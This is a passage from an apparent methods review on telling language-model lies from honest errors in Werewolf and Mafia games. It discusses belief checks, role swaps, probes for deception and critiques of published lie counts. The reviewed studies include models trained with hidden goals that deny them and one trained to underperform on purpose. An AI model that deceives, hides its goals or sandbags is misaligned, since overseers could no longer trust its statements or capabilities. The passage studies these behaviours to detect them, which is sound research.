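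One of their experiments suggests that the reasoning is still informative. They chose multiple-choice questions that a model had answered the same way in all ten attempts, then added a hint that pointed to another answer. Detectors that read the model's internal activity had to tell whether its new answer matched the original. Every detector was more accurate with the reasoning left in on the two model families tested that way, Nemotron-3 and Kimi K3. The reasoning helped to reveal when a model had departed from its original answer, though it may not have contained the full cause.

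If the program uses separate calls for reasoning and speech, a researcher can test whether a particular passage of the reasoning affected the speech. In the second example, the researcher changes P1's note to "P6 died in the night" and regenerates the speech many times. If the false claim disappears, the mistaken note probably caused it. If P1 keeps making the claim, something else is causing it, perhaps an old summary that contains the same mistake.

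### Asking before the player speaks

A *belief check* is a separate private question that tests what the model takes to be true when it speaks. Ren and colleagues built MASK around such questions. Each example has a proposition with a known answer, a prompt that gives the model a reason to misstate it, and neutral questions about the same fact. They write $S$ for the model's statement under pressure, $B$ for its belief and $T$ for the truth:

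$$\text{lie: } S \neq B \qquad\qquad \text{inaccuracy: } B \neq T$$

MASK doesn't test separately whether the model intends to mislead, and instead uses situations in which a false answer would plausibly mislead someone.

The two comparisons are independent, so a model can fail one, both or neither. In the table below, P1 speaks about P6, who died in the night.

| What P1 believes about P6 | What P1 says | Result |
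|---|---|---|
| Died in the night | "P6 died in the night" | Honest and accurate |
| Died in the night | "P6 was voted out" | Lie |
| Was voted out | "P6 was voted out" | Error |
| Was voted out | "P6 is still alive" | Lie by a player who is also mistaken |
| Was voted out | "P6 died in the night" | Lie that happens to be true |

To measure the speaker's belief, $B$, the researchers ask it about the fact three times without pressure. For yes-or-no propositions, they add two indirect questions about related details. A language model identifies the answer each response commits to, and a program compares these answers. If the speaker lacks the knowledge or contradicts itself, the researchers record "no belief" and do not count the statement as a lie. The automatic procedure matched their hand labels in 86.4% of 150 examples.

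Among ten prominent models, all from early 2025 or before, the share of examples containing a lie ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. A test of accuracy alone could not have produced these figures, because it would not have separated lies from mistakes.

*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) explains that MASK skips the belief questions when a prompt privately gives the model the facts and encourages it to tell a false story, because the facts are already in the prompt. Werewolf resembles these examples, but a Werewolf study can't skip the questions, because a player can get a fact wrong even when its prompt states it. The GLM-3 players who kept watching a dead player, for example, had a list of the living players in their prompts.

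For Werewolf, the researcher saves the exact text that P1's model received before its speech. After the speech, the researcher knows which claims to check and can go back to the saved text, replacing the request for a speech with a question: "How did P6 leave the game? By a vote, in the night, still in the game, or not sure?" The question doesn't mention P1's claim or hint at the right answer. The researcher asks it several times, shuffling the options, and adds a related question such as "Whom did the players vote out on day 1?" The researcher keeps all the answers out of the game.

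The werewolf's instructions to deceive are still in the saved text, so P1 may lie in the belief check too. The researcher should tell P1 in the question that no one else will read the answer and that it can't affect the game. The researcher can also ask P1 who its partner is. If P1 claims to be a villager with no partner, it is still lying about its role, and its answer about P6 isn't reliable evidence of what it believes.

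Asking the model about one fact also draws its attention to that fact. While preparing a speech about P4, P1 might carelessly repeat another player's mistake about P6. Asked directly about P6, it might find the announcement in its prompt and answer correctly, which would make the error look like a lie. Consistently wrong answers are therefore good evidence of an error, but correct ones show only that P1 could find the fact, so the researcher needs other evidence that P1 used it when speaking.

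### Beliefs recorded during games

Two Werewolf studies from 2026 record beliefs during play, but neither checks what speakers believe about their own claims. In one, by Gao and colleagues, the recorded beliefs are the program's running estimates of who might be a werewolf. For each player, the program estimates the probability $b$ that another player holds a certain role, and updates it after events such as votes and role claims:

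$$\operatorname{logit}(b_{\text{new}}) = \operatorname{logit}(b_{\text{old}}) + w \cdot d \cdot c$$

Here $\operatorname{logit}(b)$ is $\ln\frac{b}{1-b}$, $w$ is the weight of that kind of event, $d$ is the direction in which it shifts the estimate, and $c$ is the credibility of its source. Suppose P5 gives P4 a 30% chance of being a werewolf and then hears an accusation. With the invented values $w = 0.8$, $d = 1$ and $c = 0.5$, the estimate rises to 39%.

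The researchers set the weights by hand, and the language model does not affect the estimates. Its actions agreed with them only about 21% of the time. A werewolf that votes against the estimate may be deceiving the others, but it may also have misread the game or noticed something the program missed. Gao and colleagues distinguish harmful, justified and strategic departures from the estimates, but leave classifying them at scale to future work.

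In the other study, *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?* (2026), Yang, Wu and colleagues asked models directly about their beliefs. They generated 200 seven-player games and marked 1,224 messages in which one player suspected or accused another. They then gave 40 openly available model configurations the game history of a surviving player on the honest side. Each model rated the accuser and the accused from −3 (strongly village) to +3 (strongly werewolf), read the message, and reported how much its view had changed.

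When a model already trusted the accuser, its suspicion of the accused rose by 0.94 points on average if the accuser was on the honest side and by 0.96 if the accuser was on the werewolf side. So if P1, a werewolf, falsely accuses P4 and P5, a villager, repeats the accusation, P5 may sincerely believe it.

The method collects ratings from listeners. It also shows each model its own earlier rating, which Yang and colleagues acknowledge may anchor the second. To study speakers, a researcher would have to question them at the point just before they spoke.

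The closest existing tool comes from *MafiaScope* (Karpov, Grigorenko and Ayuyev, 2026), which put private questions to every living player in games of Mafia after each public statement. The program asks the questions on a copy of the player's conversation and never adds the questions or answers to the original. An audit of 113,794 messages found no trace of them in the text the players used. The Mafia team won 84 of 120 games with the questions and 89 of 120 without. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −15.3 to +7.1 percentage points, so the comparison found no clear effect but can't exclude a moderate one.

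In 30 games played by a DeepSeek model, players outside the Mafia made 722 judgements about roles with a stated confidence of at least 80 out of 100, and 279 of these were wrong. A confident false accusation can therefore be sincere. The players' answers were also related to their votes. A player's latest top suspect matched its vote in 176 of 204 cases (86.3%), compared with 23.5% expected from random choice.

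When Karpov and colleagues repeated questions five times at each of nine saved moments, 42 of the 90 pairs of answers disagreed. Most of the variation came from introductions and night actions. Answers about an announced death ought to vary less, but a researcher should measure this before relying on a single answer. Karpov and colleagues also warn that Mafia players' reports may be strategic, so even a private answer may be dishonest.

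### Regenerating the speech and swapping the role

Researchers can regenerate P1's speech from the saved text to see how often the false claim recurs, as they can with a suspected accidental disclosure. But a claim that recurs in most of the regenerated speeches could come from either a plan to deceive or a mistaken summary.

To tell an error from a lie, the researcher can change P1's role while keeping the public history fixed. Suppose P1 makes the claim in 9 of 20 speeches as a werewolf and in 8 of 20 as a villager. The werewolf's motive then seems to matter little, and the claim is probably an error. If the count instead falls from 9 as a werewolf to 0 as a villager, the role matters and a lie becomes more likely. Small differences are weak evidence. If the counts are 5 and 1, for example, a gap at least that large would appear about 18% of the time even if the role made no difference.

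The researcher should generate the speeches with the same model settings as the game and count all of them. Karpov and colleagues also generate alternative statements from saved moments in Mafia. They draw 500 candidates at a setting that makes the output more varied, and select 19 that differ in wording and in whom they vote for. This is a good way to explore how a game might have gone, which is their purpose, but the selected statements can't show how often the model would make a particular claim.

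Hollinsworth and colleagues use a definition of belief that resembles a role swap. If a model denies a statement under pressure but affirms it with high probability after the smallest change that removes the pressure, they treat the statement as the model's belief. Turning a werewolf into a villager is a much bigger change. P1 loses its partner's name and its memory of attacking P6, and it may have to explain earlier speeches that make no sense for a villager.

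A smaller change is to keep P1's role and private information but tell it that it now wins if the honest side wins. This removes its motive to mislead the village. The instruction may be confusing, so the researcher should first check that P1 understands its new goal.

Even a clear difference between roles doesn't prove that a model lied, because the role can affect mistakes too. GPT-3.5 made obvious errors far more often as a werewolf than in other roles, and Wu and colleagues attributed this mainly to accidental disclosures.

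A model may also hold different beliefs in different roles. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud provider and to deny having this goal. They also trained it to behave like the original model with free users. Their detector flagged 94% of its denials to business customers but only 2% of the same denials to free users. They suggest the persona for free users may "believe" it has no hidden goal. If so, P1 playing a villager may not accurately report what it believed as a werewolf.

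### Deception without proof of intent

Some researchers avoid the question of intention by defining deception through its effects. *AI Deception* defines a signal as deceptive if the receiver's resulting action benefits or could benefit the sender, the action is reasonable given what the receiver now believes, and that belief conflicts with the sender's own. On this account, P1's claim to be the seer is deceptive if P5 believes it and votes against P4, whatever P1 intended.

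This definition still refers to the sender's belief, so it doesn't make belief checks unnecessary. But the survey goes further in its discussion of hallucination. It proposes that a false output can count as deception, without proof of intent, if it meets three criteria:

- *Adaptivity*: the output becomes more likely as it becomes more useful to the sender.
- *Persistence*: it recurs in similar situations and grows stronger over time.
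- *Causal impact*: it changes what the receiver believes and does, to the sender's benefit, and controlled experiments can confirm this.

The survey treats a hallucination that happens to help as an error, on the grounds that such benefits are unlikely to recur reliably. This is reasonable for a random slip, since a werewolf that confuses two names once and gains a vote has not shown any strategy.

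Systematic errors are harder to exclude. Suppose the program removes old votes from the prompt. Late in each game, the village asks a werewolf about its day 1 vote against an innocent player, and the werewolf denies the vote because its prompt no longer includes it. The denial recurs, the others believe it, and the werewolf survives. Such denials also become more common late in the game, when each survivor matters more, so the werewolf can seem to be adapting them to when they help most. The pattern could pass a loose test of all three criteria even though the werewolf is only reporting what its prompt contains.

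A stricter test of whether the denial is adaptive changes only how useful the denial is. If the werewolf denies the vote just as often when admitting it would help, the denial isn't adaptive. Another test restores the vote to the prompt. If the denials then stop, missing information was the likely cause.

The functional view is more persuasive when a developer has trained a model on its wins. Training could then reinforce a mistake that helps the model win, until the model makes it whenever it is useful. Whether the model represents the statement as false may matter little to someone who has to protect other people from it. But researchers who want to report how often models *lie* still have to find out, because a model can benefit from a false belief without recognising it as false.

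### Looking inside the model

Researchers with access to a model's internal numbers, called *activations*, can train a *probe* on them. A probe is a small classifier that learns from labelled examples to predict something about the text the model is processing, such as whether a statement is a lie. *Lies We Can See* (2026) reports that Golechha and Garriga-Alonso used probes in 2025 to detect deception in the hidden-role game Among Us. Probes won't work on a model that researchers can reach only through a company's text interface.

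If every liar in a probe's training games is an impostor, the probe may learn to recognise impostors rather than lies. *Looking Into The Past* (2026), a study of Avalon, separates detecting a role from detecting a deceptive message, because players on both sides may lie. Training data for a Werewolf probe should therefore include true statements by werewolves and lies by villagers.

The data must also separate lies from errors, which is harder. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained their probes on up to 152,980 transcripts from 28 sources, including deception games run with Golechha and Garriga-Alonso's program. They label a statement as a knowing falsehood if it contradicts a fact established earlier in the transcript, assuming that a competent model believes clear evidence in its context. This is sensible for a short conversation with a strong model. But the rule would label P5's honest mistake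 in saying that P7 died in the night as a knowing falsehood, because P5 was present at the vote.

Their other tests show that such probes can detect more than a contradiction in the text. In one, two models denied having the same hidden goal. Only one had it, so the same denial was a lie from that model and honest from the other. The researchers removed the private reasoning and scored the denials. A randomly chosen lie scored higher than a randomly chosen honest denial 99.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

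Five of eight models with hidden goals scored between 90.4% and 99.7% on the same measure, but one, trained to underperform in mathematics, scored 63%. Its score rose to 93% once the text included an example of the hidden behaviour. Hollinsworth and colleagues think the model may not have believed it had the goal until it saw the example. They provide further evidence for this, but a low score alone could mean either that the speaker was sincere or that the probe missed a lie.

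The researchers also tried a much simpler measure, which did about as well as their most complex probe. They asked the model whether it had responded truthfully and compared the probabilities it gave to admitting and denying a lie. The median score across the eight models was 91.3%, compared with 90.8% for the probe. A Werewolf study with access to these probabilities should therefore try this measure before training a probe.

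These tests compare lies with honest denials, so they don't show whether a probe can separate a werewolf's lie about a death from a villager's mistake about one. Testing this would require lies and errors from both sides, labelled with the help of belief checks. High probe scores for the honest side's errors would suggest that the probe detects falsehood, while high scores for werewolves' true statements would suggest that it detects the role. Any mistakes in the belief checks would also carry over to the probe through its labels.

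### Reaching a verdict

No single method is reliable enough, but a belief check works well combined with reading the speaker's private reasoning and running a test that removes the motive to mislead. The table below applies to statements already known from the game record to be false.

| Belief check | Other evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Steady answers contradict the statement | The reasoning plans this claim, or the claim mostly disappears without the motive | Lie |
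| Steady answers agree with the statement | The reasoning contains the same mistake, or the claim is about as common without the motive | Error |
| Steady answers contradict the statement, but the player has a related fact wrong | The reasoning gives the wrong fact as grounds for the lie | Lie built on an error |
| Answers vary, or the player fails a control question such as who its partner is | Any | Undetermined |
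| Steady answers | The other evidence is missing or points the other way | Undetermined |

The findings in the next table are invented. The researcher asks each player five times from the saved text and generates 20 speeches with the motive and 20 without it. P4 accused P7 in a speech on day 1.

| Statement | Belief check | Other evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) P1: "P6 was voted out." | "By a vote" five times | The reasoning contains the same mistake; 9 speeches with the motive, 8 without | Error |
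| (b) P1: "I am the seer and P4 is a werewolf." | P1 correctly names its role and its partner, P2, five times | The reasoning plans both claims; 14 speeches with the motive, none without | Lie, in both parts |
| (c) P5: "P7 died in the night." | "In the night" three times, "by a vote" twice | The reasoning doesn't mention P7 | Undetermined |
| (e) P1: "P4 said nothing yesterday." | P1 answers five times that P4 spoke and accused P2 | P1 plans to make the others forget the accusation; 11 speeches with the motive, 1 without | Lie built on an error |

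Statement (a) is an error even though P1 has an obvious motive to deceive, because P1 gives the same wrong answer in private and makes the claim almost as often when it has no reason to mislead anyone. P5's statement is probably an error too, since the witch gains nothing from it. The table lists it as undetermined because P5 has no steady belief about P7, and counting P5 as honest by default would assume what the researcher is trying to find out.

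Statement (e) is a lie, because P1 knows that P4 spoke. But P1 is trying to hide an accusation that P4 never made. A study should count the lie once and record P1's mistake about the accusation separately, since the lie shows both an intention to mislead and a poor grasp of the game. If P1 had answered instead that P4 was silent, (e) would have been an error, even if P1 said it to deceive the village into suspecting an innocent player, because P1 would have thought it was true.

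These checks take 45 extra model calls per statement, or more if the program writes the reasoning and the speech separately. A study with thousands of false statements would have to apply them to a random sample from each side.

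## What is counted when lies are labelled by motive, role or self-report

Finding out what one speaker believed can take dozens of model calls, so many studies use a shortcut. Some count a false statement as a lie if the speaker had a motive to mislead. Others label a statement deceptive because of the speaker's assigned role (a *role label*) or because the speaking model said it was deceptive (a *self-report label*). All three shortcuts can count errors as lies, though each is based on a sensible idea.

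### Judging by motive

Xu and colleagues rely largely on motive to identify what they call camouflage, in which a player conceals its identity or misleads others. A werewolf benefits when others believe its claim to be a villager, so faulty memory is unlikely to explain every such claim. To test whether the behaviour came from Werewolf games in the model's training data, they gave the roles unrelated names, such as "pretty girl" for the werewolf. Similar behaviour still appeared.

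They also read the seer's remark that Player 1 was "talking active" as a cover for what the seer had learned at night. But Player 3, the villager in their printed game, ran on the same model as the seer and called Player 1 "very quiet during the night" when it had nothing to hide. The seer's remark may therefore not have come from a motive to hide anything.

The seer probably chose its suspect because of its night check, although two of the other six players were werewolves, so a random accusation had a one in three chance of being right. Its stated reason is harder to explain. The seer may have planned it to hide what it had found, or it may have needed a reason and given the kind this model tends to give. The reason may even have been true. The printed remark doesn't mention the night, and "talking active" could be a fair description if Player 1 had already spoken that day, but Xu and colleagues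 don't print the earlier speeches. It would help to regenerate the seer's speech with a night check that shows Player 1 is innocent. If the seer still remarks on how much Player 1 talks, the remark is unlikely to be a cover for a finding.

Player 3's speech also had effects that make it look cleverer than it probably was. In it, Player 3 asked who the seer might be and said it did not want to reveal its own identity yet. The witch concluded that Player 3 might be the seer. That night the guard protected Player 3 for the same reason, and the werewolf Player 1 voted to kill it. Nothing in the printed game shows that Player 3 planned this, and its false claim the next day that Player 1 was not a werewolf suggests confusion. A commentator could still easily describe the speech as a decoy, because a villager greatly helps its side by drawing an attack away from the real seer. The real seer gained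 little from this, as it spent its next three checks on Player 3.

Xu and colleagues do not count invented grounds for an accusation as hallucinations. This rule makes sense for people, who usually know when they are making something up. But if it were applied to a language model, it would treat Player 3's remark and the seer's alike, and neither would count as a hallucination.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hallucination to Scheming*, a survey of 50 tests of deception in language models, explain why a motive isn't enough to show strategic deception. A model might tell a user that a supplement has strong clinical evidence behind it because it lacks accurate information, because it learned in training to agree with people, or because it has a goal that the user's false belief would serve. Shi and colleagues use "deception" more broadly than the definition given earlier, so even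 a hallucination counts as "behavioral" deception, but they call deception *strategic* only when there is evidence that the system pursues an objective, represents misleading the listener as a way to advance it, and chose the output for that reason. The seer's role supplies the objective, but the printed example has no evidence for the other two conditions.

The problem grows when researchers count cases. Xu and colleagues gave honest players advice drawn from earlier games, ran 50 games for each amount of experience, and compared the average number of camouflage behaviours on each side. They conclude that villagers can learn to deceive from experience. But they don't explain how they separated camouflage from error, so some of the villagers' supposed deceptions may resemble Player 3's remark. The games also lasted noticeably longer when the advice came from 30 earlier games. If the averages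 are per game, longer games would raise them even if villagers deceived no more often per speech.

### Judging by role

To label lies by role, a researcher looks up who the werewolves were and treats their speech as deceptive, without judging individual statements. Kao, Vats and Davis (2026) do this in *Hidden in Plain Text* for a version of Mafia with two mafiosi, eight bystanders and no special powers. They reason that the mafia is a deceptive role and write, "we define its utterances as lies".

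Labelling statements by role has some merit. A mafioso has to hide its role for the whole game, and even its true statements may help it do so. If the question is how well a player stays hidden, it may not matter which of its statements were false. The labels become a problem when the result is used to measure how well the player lies.

Kao and colleagues ran 35 games in which GPT-4o played every seat. Players could speak whenever they chose during a timed discussion, instead of taking turns. The researchers then removed the roles of eliminated players from the transcripts and gave the edited transcripts to another model, GPT-4-Turbo, which had to name the two mafia members. They did the same with 28 games between people recruited online. They treated lower accuracy by this detector as a sign of better deception by the mafia.

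The table shows how often the detector found at least one of the two mafiosi. The counts are calculated from the percentages that Kao and colleagues report.

| Transcript up to | Games between models | Games between people |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 11 of 35 (31%) | 13 of 28 (46%) |
| Day 2 | 18 of 35 (51%) | 16 of 28 (57%) |
| Day 3 | 22 of 32 (69%) | 17 of 23 (74%) |
| Day 4 | 7 of 9 (78%) | 5 of 8 (63%) |
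| All transcripts | 58 of 111 (52%) | 51 of 87 (59%) |
| Random guessing | 38% | 40% |

Kao and colleagues conclude that language models deceive better than people and say this holds consistently across days, but people did better on day 4. They report no significance test. Their 111 and 87 transcripts are versions of 35 and 28 games at different lengths, so they aren't independent. Even if they were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the overall difference would run from 20 points in the models' favour to 8 points in people's favour. The human games also had slightly fewer players on average, which makes guessing easier. Measured against random guessing, the models' advantage shrinks from 6.4 points to 3.8.

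### How errors change the detection score

Errors on either side can change the mafia's deception score without any change in how well the mafia lies. Suppose a bystander wrongly says that someone died in the night when the players had voted that person out. The detector may treat the mistake as an attempt to confuse the village and name the bystander instead of a mafioso, which improves the mafia's score. The same mistake by a mafioso, or an accidental disclosure, may draw suspicion and lower the score. If everyone makes frequent mistakes, a mafioso's mistakes no longer stand out, so a model that can barely follow the game could look like an excellent deceiver.

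The detector makes mistakes too. Kao and colleagues print two of its explanations for games in which the mafiosi were Stevie and River. Each time, it correctly identifies River but picks a bystander instead of Stevie. In one, it picks Elliot partly because Elliot had accused River and voted against him. Kao and colleagues note that this is a poor reason, since mafiosi rarely vote against each other, but they still treat the mistake as evidence of subtle deception by the players. Neither explanation mentions Stevie, so nothing in them suggests that anything Stevie said misled the detector.

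Kao and colleagues found and fixed one source of errors. An early version of the program used "vote" for both the daytime elimination and the mafia's choice of victim at night. The final version uses "lynch" for the first and "kill" for the second. In the early version, a mafioso called Finley confused the two. When asked for a victim, it reasoned that it was choosing whom to vote out and that Kennedy was suspicious for copying other players' questions without adding anything. A mafioso knows everyone's role, so Finley seems to have been reasoning like a bystander. It named Kennedy, whom its partner had already chosen, so its answer alone would not have revealed the confusion. If Finley had voiced the same suspicion in public, it would have counted as a lie under the role label.

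The two sets of transcripts also differ in length. The models sent about 269 messages per game, averaging 110 words, while people sent about 73, averaging 6, so a game had roughly 29,500 words for the models and 430 for people. Kao and colleagues consider whether the text was too long for the detector, and reply that it did better when it received more days of text. However, each extra day also adds a night in which the mafia can kill a player, and anyone they kill can't be a mafioso. By day 3 there are usually two such players. Ignoring them and guessing at random among the other eight would find at least one mafioso 46% of the time, compared with 38% at the start. The detector could therefore improve with each day even if the length of the text made it worse at reading the discussion.

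A better comparison would use messages of similar length, several detectors and many more games. It would also report how often each detector accused a bystander who had just said something false. If removing bystanders' false statements from the transcripts made the mafia easier to find, those errors had been inflating the mafia's score.

### Describing how werewolves talk

Role labels can still support a more modest claim. In *Tells of a Lying Machine*, Cui and colleagues studied 5,404 public utterances from 150 Chinese Werewolf games played by 12 models. Despite the title, they did not check whether any statement was true or false, and they claim only to describe language associated with a role.

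A simple comparison of the two sides would be misleading, because different roles have different things to talk about. Seers report their checks, for example, and werewolves often pretend to be seers. Cui and colleagues show how large this effect is. A simple text classifier told the werewolf side from ordinary villagers with 88.1% accuracy, which might look like successful lie detection. But the same kind of classifier told honest players with special roles from ordinary villagers with 89.8% accuracy, although both groups were on the honest side. (Utterances from one game could appear in both the training and test data, so these figures may overstate how well the classifiers would do on new games.)

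Their main comparison therefore leaves out the seer, witch, hunter, guard and wolf king. It compares 1,394 utterances by ordinary werewolves with 1,791 by ordinary villagers, adjusting for utterance length and the model that produced each utterance. Werewolves still used more words expressing certainty and more words expressing uncertainty. They also appeared to use more emotional language, but this difference came almost entirely from *tai*, the Chinese word for "too", as in "too much of a coincidence". Without that word, the difference fell from 0.139 to 0.002 dictionary matches per 100 words.

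The restriction doesn't make the two groups equal, because werewolves still know their partners and have a different goal. An ordinary werewolf that pretends to be the seer also stays in the comparison. Some of the differences may also reflect mistakes. These problems don't undermine Cui and colleagues' claim, which is about wording, but they would undermine any use of the results as a list of signs that a model is lying.

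They also ran an experiment that holds the public discussion fixed. From 111 of the games they took 200 moments at which a villager was about to speak. Six models then wrote a speech for each moment under three conditions:

| Condition | Role in the prompt | Instruction | Change in certainty words | Change in emotional words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C0 | Villager | Speak normally | – | – |
| C1 | Werewolf | Speak as a villager | +0.164 | +0.095 |
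| C2 | Werewolf | Avoid suspicion | +0.178 | +0.064 |

The changes are averages over 1,200 combinations of a moment and a model:

$$\Delta^{(c)} = \frac{1}{1200}\sum_{i=1}^{1200}\left[S\big(x_i^{(c)}\big) - S\big(x_i^{(0)}\big)\right]$$

Here $x_i^{(c)}$ is the speech under condition C1 or C2, $x_i^{(0)}$ is the villager's speech for the same moment and model, and $S$ is the number of word-list matches per 100 words of speech. Some longer expressions count twice, so $S$ isn't a simple percentage. The increase in emotional words again disappears under C1 when *tai* is removed from the list.

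This is better evidence than the comparison of finished games that the prompt itself changes how a model talks, because the earlier discussion is identical. But the werewolf's identity and instructions change together, so the experiment can't separate their effects, as Cui and colleagues acknowledge. A fourth condition, in which a villager is told to avoid suspicion, would help. Villagers also need to avoid suspicion, and if those given this instruction start to sound more certain too, the change has little to do with being a werewolf.

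The experiment also leaves out much of what makes lying in Werewolf possible. The werewolf's prompt doesn't name its partners or describe what happened at night, so the werewolf knows no more about the other players than the villager does. It can lie about its own role, but it may be guessing when it accuses an innocent player. A researcher would have to check the 3,600 speeches against the discussion each model received to find out whether the werewolf prompt produces more false statements as well as different wording.

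### Asking the speaker to label itself

Labelling lies by self-report has an advantage over using motive or role because it should exclude honest errors. A player that misremembers a death believes what it says, so it should describe the statement as honest. Agarwal and colleagues build *WOLF* around this idea. For every public statement, the speaker assesses its own honesty and the other players rate how deceptive the statement seems. The speaker also fills in a reasoning field, which Agarwal and colleagues say separates deliberate deception from mistakes and hallucinations.

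Their counts by role give these rates:

| Speaker | Statements | Deceptive by the speaker's own report | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Villager | 150 | 107 | 71% |
| Werewolf | 74 | 56 | 76% |
| Seer | 61 | 45 | 74% |
| Doctor | 39 | 27 | 69% |
| All | 324 | 235 | 73% |

Villagers have no special role to hide and usually benefit from being believed, yet they reported deception in 71% of their statements. The werewolves' rate is only 4.3 percentage points higher. With so few statements, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −7.8 to +16.5 points, and it should be wider because statements from the same game are related. These counts don't show that werewolves deceived more often than villagers. The game instructs only werewolves to mislead the village, so a measure of lying that doesn't clearly separate them from villagers is probably measuring something else as well.

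The villagers may have answered correctly in a sense. *WOLF* counts omission as deception, and a villager that keeps a suspicion to itself has left something out. A separate breakdown by type shows how much this matters:

| Speaker's own label | Statements | Average share of listeners who flagged it as deceptive |
|---|---|---|
| None | 426 | 51.4% |
| Omission | 129 | 57.5% |
| Distortion | 76 | 35.5% |
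| Misdirection | 51 | 45.5% |
| Fabrication | 28 | 40.1% |

Omissions make up 45% of the 284 statements that speakers labelled deceptive, and fabrications only 10%. A reader who takes "deceptive" to mean "false" will misunderstand what these players did. Omission is worth measuring, as only 18% of the 50 tests in Shi and colleagues' survey do so, but omissions shouldn't be counted as lies, since speakers may leave things out simply because speeches are short.

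Werewolves' errors can still be counted as lies. Their prompt tells them to mislead the others, so a werewolf that has misremembered a vote may call its statement deceptive because deceiving is its job. Researchers can use the reasoning field to correct this label only if the werewolf wrote there what it believed about the vote.

### Figures that do not fit together

The best-known result from Agarwal and colleagues is that werewolves made deceptive statements in 31% of their turns. This is hard to reconcile with the 76% in their counts by role. The sizes of the samples don't match either:

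| Figures in *WOLF* | Number of items | Share deceptive by self-report |
|---|---|---|
| Headline result | 7,320 statements, of which the rate covers werewolves' turns | 31% |
| Counts by role | 324 statements | 73% (werewolves 76%) |
| Counts by type | 710 statements | 40% |
| Judgements by other players | 1,711 judgements | 72% |

The 324 statements can't be a full count of 100 games, as that would be about three statements per game. They may come from a small sample. Agarwal and colleagues also report a figure of 69.4%. If it refers to the same 324 statements, it corresponds to 225 of them, ten fewer than the total for the four roles. The remaining 30.6% rounds to 31%, so the 31% could be the share of honest statements, mistakenly reported as the share of deceptive ones. This is only a guess, and the headline figure may instead use a larger sample or a different definition of a turn.

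The paper appeared at a NeurIPS workshop, and the abstract on the conference's website repeats the 31% but gives the number of statements as 7,230, probably because someone swapped two digits. The abstract doesn't explain the other differences. Until someone recomputes the figure from the logs, the 31% is a poor estimate of how often werewolves deceive and a worse estimate of how often they lie.

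### Scoring listeners against self-reports

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that models deceive well but detect deception poorly, and the labels also affect the second finding. The study treats the speaker's self-report as the right answer and scores the other players against it. If a villager keeps a suspicion to itself and reports an omission, a listener who judges the villager honest is scored as missing a deception. If a werewolf makes an honest mistake and reports that it was being honest, a listener who suspects it because of that mistake gets no credit.

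The judgement counts are weak evidence that listeners can detect deception. Listeners flagged a statement as deceptive 915 times, and the speaker's own label agreed 702 times, a precision of 77%. But speakers had labelled the statement deceptive in 72% of all judgements, so flagging statements at random would have given a precision of about 72%. The abstract reports a precision of 71% to 73%, which is no better than random flagging. The reported overall accuracy was about 52%, whereas a listener who flagged every statement would have been right in 72% of judgements.

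Some of these summary figures are also wrong or averaged in a way that isn't explained. The reported accuracy is 52%, but the counts give 57%. Listeners reportedly caught 48% of deceptive statements overall but between 51% and 61% in each of the four role groups, and a pooled rate can't be lower than every rate it combines.

Listeners flagged 57.5% of omissions and 40.1% of fabrications in Agarwal and colleagues' figures, the reverse of the paper's statement that listeners often miss omissions and flag fabrications more reliably. Listeners even flagged statements labelled honest more often than fabrications. Only 28 statements were fabrications, so the difference may not mean much, but it doesn't support the paper's explanation.

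One of their results doesn't depend on self-reports. Average suspicion of werewolves rose from about 52% to 62% over the rounds, while suspicion of villagers and the doctor stayed around 44% to 46%. This compares listeners' ratings with the speakers' actual roles, so it is better evidence that players gradually learned whom to suspect. It doesn't show that they detected lies, because a werewolf can also draw suspicion through its votes, its mistakes or an accidental disclosure.

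Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the labels come from the models and are subjective, and that asking players to assess themselves may change how they behave. They also acknowledge that fixing the roles, players and length of debate may leave out longer strategies and alliances, and that results from Werewolf may not hold elsewhere. They suggest that the ratings by other players partly make up for the subjective labels, but this would be more convincing if those ratings had been used to correct the labels instead of being scored against them.

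They have also released their prompts, outputs and logs so that others can relabel the statements. The villagers' 107 self-reported deceptions would be a good place to start. Checking them against the game record would show how many contain anything false, and reading the reasoning fields of those that do would show whether the villager was mistaken or had a reason to lie.

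## Estimating how many counted lies are errors

No Werewolf study appears to have measured how many of its counted lies are errors, though some nearly have the data to do so. Yang and colleagues recorded which side each accuser and target was on, but they measured only how listeners reacted and left the study of speakers to future work. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy*, ran 30 seven-player games to test whether a player's wording affects how others treat that player. Their program generates each public statement by converting a structured act, such as claiming a role or reporting a seer's check, into an ordinary sentence. The structured act stays in the game record, so a researcher could count false claims on both sides without using a model to interpret the speeches. But none of the acts they name reports a death or a vote, so this count would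 miss many memory errors.

Without a direct measurement, a researcher can estimate the share from how often each side says something false.

### From two rates to a share

Honest players rarely have a reason to misstate a death or a vote, so their rate of false statements can serve as an *error baseline*. Call this rate $e$ and the werewolf side's rate $f$. Among $N$ checked claims by werewolves, $fN$ are false. If werewolves make errors as often as honest players do, $eN$ of their claims are errors, so the share of their false claims that are errors is

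$$\text{share} = \frac{eN}{fN} = \frac{e}{f}$$

In the invented games played without a supplied record, honest players made 90 false statements in 1,000 and werewolves made 120 in 1,000. The formula gives 9% / 12% = 75%, so about 90 of the werewolves' 120 false statements would be errors and the other 30 would be lies.

This is correct only if both rates cover the same kinds of claim, honest players never lie, and both sides are equally prone to error. Two more terms relax the last two conditions. If a fraction $h$ of the honest side's false statements are lies, and werewolves make errors $k$ times as often as honest players, then

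$$\text{share} = \frac{k\,(1-h)\,e}{f}$$

"As often" can also mean two things. A werewolf that lies in a fifth of its claims has only the other four fifths in which to make an honest mistake. If the two sides are equally error-prone in the claims they make sincerely, and $l$ is the fraction of werewolf claims that are lies, then $f = l + (1-l)e$. Solving for $l$ gives a lower share:

$$\text{share} = \frac{e\,(1-f)}{f\,(1-e)}$$

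For the invented games this gives 73% instead of 75%. The difference grows when false statements are common.

A checker's false alarms push the estimate up because they add almost the same amount to both rates. Suppose the true rates are 5% and 12%, so that errors make up 42% of the werewolves' false claims. A checker that catches every false claim but also flags 4% of the true ones would give rates of 8.8% and 15.5%, raising the estimated share to 57%. Researchers should therefore correct both rates for false alarms before dividing them.

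### The rates in QUACK

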